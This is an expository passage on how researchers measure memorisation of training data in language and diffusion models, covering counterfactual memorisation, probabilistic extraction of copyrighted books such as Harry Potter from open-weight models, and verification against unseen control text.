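If the model gives the recorded token the highest probability at every point in the sentence, someone can type "The truck" and recover the rest by greedy decoding, which means always taking the model's most probable next token. Each correct token keeps the text identical to the training sentence, so the next token is correct too. Fitting the labels along a passage therefore amounts to storing the passage, apart from the opening words that the tester typed. The labels of the 100 frog and truck photographs were a tiny fraction of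 the data, but in a language model nearly all of the input is also a label.

Fitting a label is still different from memorising it. A language model can print the numbers from 1 to 100 without memorising any particular list. Some researchers call a token memorised whenever the model's top choice matches the token in the training data. *Memorization in deep learning* objects that this measures only accuracy.

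Counterfactual memorisation, which Chiyuan Zhang and co-authors proposed in 2021, is the text version of the memorisation score. For a training method $A$, a training set $S$ and a text $x$ in it, the score is

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,x) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim A(S)}[M(f,x)] - \mathbb{E}_{f \sim A(S^{\setminus x})}[M(f,x)].$$

Here $M(f,x)$ measures how well model $f$ does on the text $x$, for example the share of its tokens that $f$ predicts correctly, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training runs.

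If models trained with a certain blog post predict 90% of its tokens and models trained without it predict 40%, the post scores the difference, 0.5. A software licence that appears on thousands of web pages would score about zero, as a photograph with a near-duplicate does. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues count copies in their definition: a string is *k*-eidetically memorised if some prompt makes the model output it and at most $k$ training examples contain it. A private phone number may be in only one document, while a city's postcode may be in thousands and count as common knowledge.

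Diffusion models also have labels that contain the input. Training adds random noise to a photograph, and the network has to output the clean photograph (or, equivalently, the noise). If the network fitted this task perfectly on its training images $x_1, \dots, x_n$, its output for a noisy picture $z$ would be a weighted average of them:

$$D(z) = \frac{w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n}{w_1 + \dots + w_n}, \qquad w_i = e^{-\|z-x_i\|^2/(2\sigma^2)},$$

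where $\sigma$ is the noise level. Suppose the squared distances from $z$ to the two nearest photographs are 10 and 12. At $\sigma = 1$, the nearer one counts 2.7 times as much, so the output is a blend. At $\sigma = 0.2$, it counts about 72 billion times as much, so the output is practically that photograph. Generation starts from pure noise and lowers $\sigma$ step by step, so this network could only end on training images. Real generators produce new pictures because they don't fit their training task perfectly.

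### Extraction by prefix and by probability

The usual test on text takes 100 tokens from a training document, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether greedy decoding produces the other 50 exactly. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) point out that people usually run language models with some randomness, so the same prompt can give different continuations. A yes-or-no test misses this. Suppose a model gives 49 of the 50 tokens a probability of 0.99 each, but gives the remaining one 0.45 and a different token 0.55. Greedy decoding picks the different token and fails the test, but random sampling produces all 50 tokens correctly more than a quarter of the time.

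They therefore compute the probability of the whole continuation, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_{50}.$$

Each factor is the probability of the recorded token given all the text before it. Running the model once over the passage gives all 50 factors without any sampling. The chance of generating the passage at least once in $n$ independent attempts is $1 - (1-p)^n$.

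| Probability of each token | Probability of all 50 | Attempts for a 95% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 580 |
| 0.87 | 0.001 | about 3,000 |
| 0.5 | $9 \times 10^{-16}$ | about $3 \times 10^{15}$ |

A model that gives each token of a long passage a probability of one half predicts the text very well, but it will almost never generate the whole passage.

### Two hundred books

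Cooper, Lemley and colleagues applied this measure to 200 books and 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated on file-sharing networks. Meta's Llama models and the Pythia models had trained on Books3. The researchers drew half of the 200 books at random and chose the other half, which included popular titles, obscure ones and books by authors who had sued Meta.

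For each book, they moved a 100-token window forward ten characters at a time and computed the probability of the window's last 50 tokens given the first 50. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%. Coverage is the share of the book's characters that fall inside at least one extracted passage.

Most models had memorised little of most books by this measure, but Llama 3.1 70B had about 96% coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The table gives coverage at stricter thresholds for that book and for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the suing authors.

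| Model | Book | Probability at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

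The average extraction rate hides this variation. It was only about 0.6% for Llama 3.1 70B in a random sample of passages from Books3. Coverage of the same book also differed between models of similar size. For *The Alchemist*, it was about 49% for Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B, although nobody outside the companies knows whether the last two were trained on Books3.

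Cooper and colleagues went further with *Harry Potter* and had Llama 3.1 70B generate the book from the first few words of its opening line. The only other original text they supplied was the chapter headings. The result was nearly identical to the real book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

A book this size takes up a small fraction of such a model's capacity. It has about 77,000 words, or some 450,000 characters. At eight bits per character, that is about as much data as 150 CIFAR-10 photographs. Storing the raw text at 3.6 bits per weight would take about a million weights, roughly one in 70,000 of those in Llama 3.1 70B.

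They also ran the procedure on text the models could not have memorised. For *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a novel published in 2025 after the models were trained, no passage had a probability above $10^{-15}$, apart from popular quotations and the copyright notice. Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, gave high probabilities only to famous quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible. The 0.1% threshold is therefore very cautious for 50-token passages.

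### Matches without memorisation

A language model's output can match its training data for reasons other than memorisation, the simplest being that the prompt contains the answer. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (2026), Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open model, to repeat 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 3,000 written later. It repeated 70.1% of the training passages exactly and 70.6% of the later ones. Anyone who tested only the training passages could have mistaken the 70.1% for extraction.

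A prompt can also give the answer away less openly. One published test treats a text as memorised if a search finds a shorter prompt, even gibberish, that makes the model output the text. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues used a version of this test on Llama 2 13B. They found short enough prompts for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also for a sentence that the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, long after the model was trained. The prompt for Brunson's sentence was 22 tokens long, one fewer than the sentence, and reused several of its words.

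Short matches are another problem, because a fluent model will often produce a common phrase that happens to be in a particular book. Even many short matches aren't strong evidence of memorisation if each could be a coincidence. Cooper criticises a 2026 study of memorised books for counting every match of five words or more, when the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The study's prompts also contained summaries of the passages. For 24 of its 243 book-model pairs, the study reported that the model had reproduced between 20% and 51% of the book, although no single output matched more than 20 consecutive words of the passage it was based on.

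Templates and repetitive text are also easy to predict. A model that has learned the standard wording of a software licence can fill in a new copy, and one given "I love you. I love you." will probably keep repeating it. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) survey the evidence and report that apparent cases of a model memorising a text after one exposure are often reconstructions from templates or frequent patterns.

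In 2021, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues found that many of the strings to which their model gave the highest probability were not memorised. They kept only strings that were much more probable than expected from a smaller model's probabilities or from how far a file-compression program could shrink them. They also used only short prompts, to rule out those containing a request to repeat a string, but admitted that no simple change to their definition would exclude every such case.

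### Comparing with text the model never saw

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues handle all these cases with one comparison. They define an extraction procedure by the model, the way of choosing tokens from its probabilities, the rule for choosing prompts, the score for each passage, and a verification step that decides whether the score is high enough to count as memorisation. The score is usually the probability of the passage. Earlier researchers had mostly left the verification step informal.

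In the new procedure, the tester collects $N$ control passages that resemble the training passages in source, format and length but were not in the training data. Near-copies of training text don't qualify as controls. The tester runs exactly the same procedure on the controls and on the passage in question, $s$, and computes

$$\hat p(s) = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls that score at least as high as } s}{N+1}.$$

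The passage counts as memorised if $\hat p(s)$ is no larger than a false-positive rate chosen in advance. With 5,000 controls and a rate of 0.1%, the passage must score higher than the fifth-highest control. If it were another unseen passage like the controls, it would be equally likely to take any place among the 5,001, so it would rank in the top five about 0.1% of the time.

The verification step rules out any explanation that applies equally to seen and unseen text. If the prompt contains the answer, or the passages follow a template, the controls also score high and the threshold rises. In the repetition experiment, the training passages would do no better than the controls, so the tester would not claim memorisation. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues had to ban such prompts, but this test doesn't need a special rule.

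The test was applied to OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. The training passages came from Wikipedia entries dated 2021 to 2023 and the controls from entries dated 2024, with 5,000 of each. Every prompt was 50 tokens long, and the model had to produce the next 10 or 50 tokens.

| | Next 10 tokens | Next 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced by greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
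| False-positive rate of that test | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability a passage must exceed at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Training passages above that probability, minus false positives | 1.06% | 2.64% |

Greedy decoding seems to show far more memorisation with 10 tokens than with 50, but false positives could account for about a quarter of the 10-token matches. With 50 tokens, the model almost never gives an unseen passage a high probability, so even a probability of one in 100,000 is strong evidence of memorisation. The 50-token test therefore finds more memorised passages, although the model reproduces fewer of them.

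Choosing good controls is difficult. Twelve of the 5,000 controls contained older text, which raised the threshold and hid real memorisation. Removing them increased the share of passages judged memorised at the strictest false-positive rate from 0.44% to 3.06%. Controls that are too unlike the training passages, such as entries about newer events, make passages seem memorised when they are not.

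For a single book there is no population to sample from, so they compared each book with a later one by the same author. They set the threshold at the highest probability of any 50-token passage in the later book, after removing quotations from older works, such as lines from Poe's "The Raven" in *Sunrise on the Reaping*. For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds were between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$. Passages above the thresholds covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, just over half of *The Hunger Games* and a little under a third of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but almost none of Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*.

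This version has no guaranteed false-positive rate, and it shares a weakness with the comparison between Harry Potter and the imaginary Leo Osborne. The training data could include web pages about *The Da Vinci Code* but none about the later book used as its control. If those pages made five tokens in a passage each ten times as probable, the probability of the whole passage would rise 100,000-fold, even if the model had memorised none of the book's text. But when Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues raised the threshold by that factor, passages above it still covered 55.6% of the book. The general conclusion is fairly secure, but passages close to the threshold are weaker evidence.

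Some researchers, including Morris and colleagues, argue that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorisation because models can complete, word for word, text that was not in their training data. Cooper and colleagues reply that these studies did not remove near-copies of training text from the examples they treated as unseen. They also argue that the test should be how probable the text is compared with similar text the model never saw, because with enough attempts a model could produce almost any text by luck.

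### Stored text that nobody can get out

A passage that fails the test may still be in the weights, because another prompt might bring it out. In the 2025 study of books, extraction covered about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. The longer prompts didn't make every book extractable or raise coverage of the new novel used as a control, so the extra passages of *Beloved* must already have been in the model.

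A model can also store text but be so unlikely to generate it that nobody could sample it in practice. A passage of *The Da Vinci Code* with a probability at the threshold of $10^{-21}$ would take about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts to generate, which at a thousand attempts per second is nearly seven times the age of the universe. Passages that are likely to appear within 100,000 attempts cover 12.3% of the book, compared with the 68.5% that counts as memorised. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore call text "extractably memorised" only if it passes the comparison with unseen text and someone could generate it in a realistic number of attempts.

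A search algorithm that follows many promising continuations at once can find some of the remaining text. It recovered 10.4% of the book word for word, using about as much computation as 20 random samples per passage. About 1.8% of the book was text that random sampling would probably have missed even after 100,000 attempts. Training a language model to behave like a chatbot can also hide memorised text without erasing it, and Cooper reports that further training can bring it back. All these measurements are therefore lower limits on how much memorised text the weights hold.

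### What is easier than with a classifier

A tester can check a language model for memorised training text without starting weights, gradients or an equation to solve. This works on models with 70 billion weights, while attacks that reconstruct images from a classifier's weights have mostly worked on training sets of a few hundred pictures. Text is also made of separate tokens, so two passages either match exactly or differ in a countable number of places. The tester doesn't have to choose a threshold for visual similarity or rule out blends of two training photographs that fit the weights equally well. Generated images don't have this advantage, because two pictures can be alike to any degree.

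Lucky guesses remain a problem, and in one way a harder one. A language model has learned what text usually looks like, so it resembles an attacker who already has a good image generator. The tester has to separate what the model stored from what it could work out, much as the 2025 trade-off theorem excludes whatever a model has learned about the source in general. Testing the model on comparable unseen text takes less computation than retraining it, but the tester has to know what was in the training data, and developers often don't disclose this.

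Attacks on classifiers mostly recover examples close to the decision boundary, which tend to be unusual, whereas the books most heavily extracted from language models were often popular. Biderman, Khan and colleagues cite evidence that a text has to appear repeatedly in training before a language model can reproduce it word for word. The difference between classifiers and language models probably arises because researchers train small classifiers on the same photographs many times, but train large language models on their data roughly once. For a language model, repetition therefore comes mostly from copies of the same text in the data. Nobody can yet predict from the training data which passages a large model will memorise.
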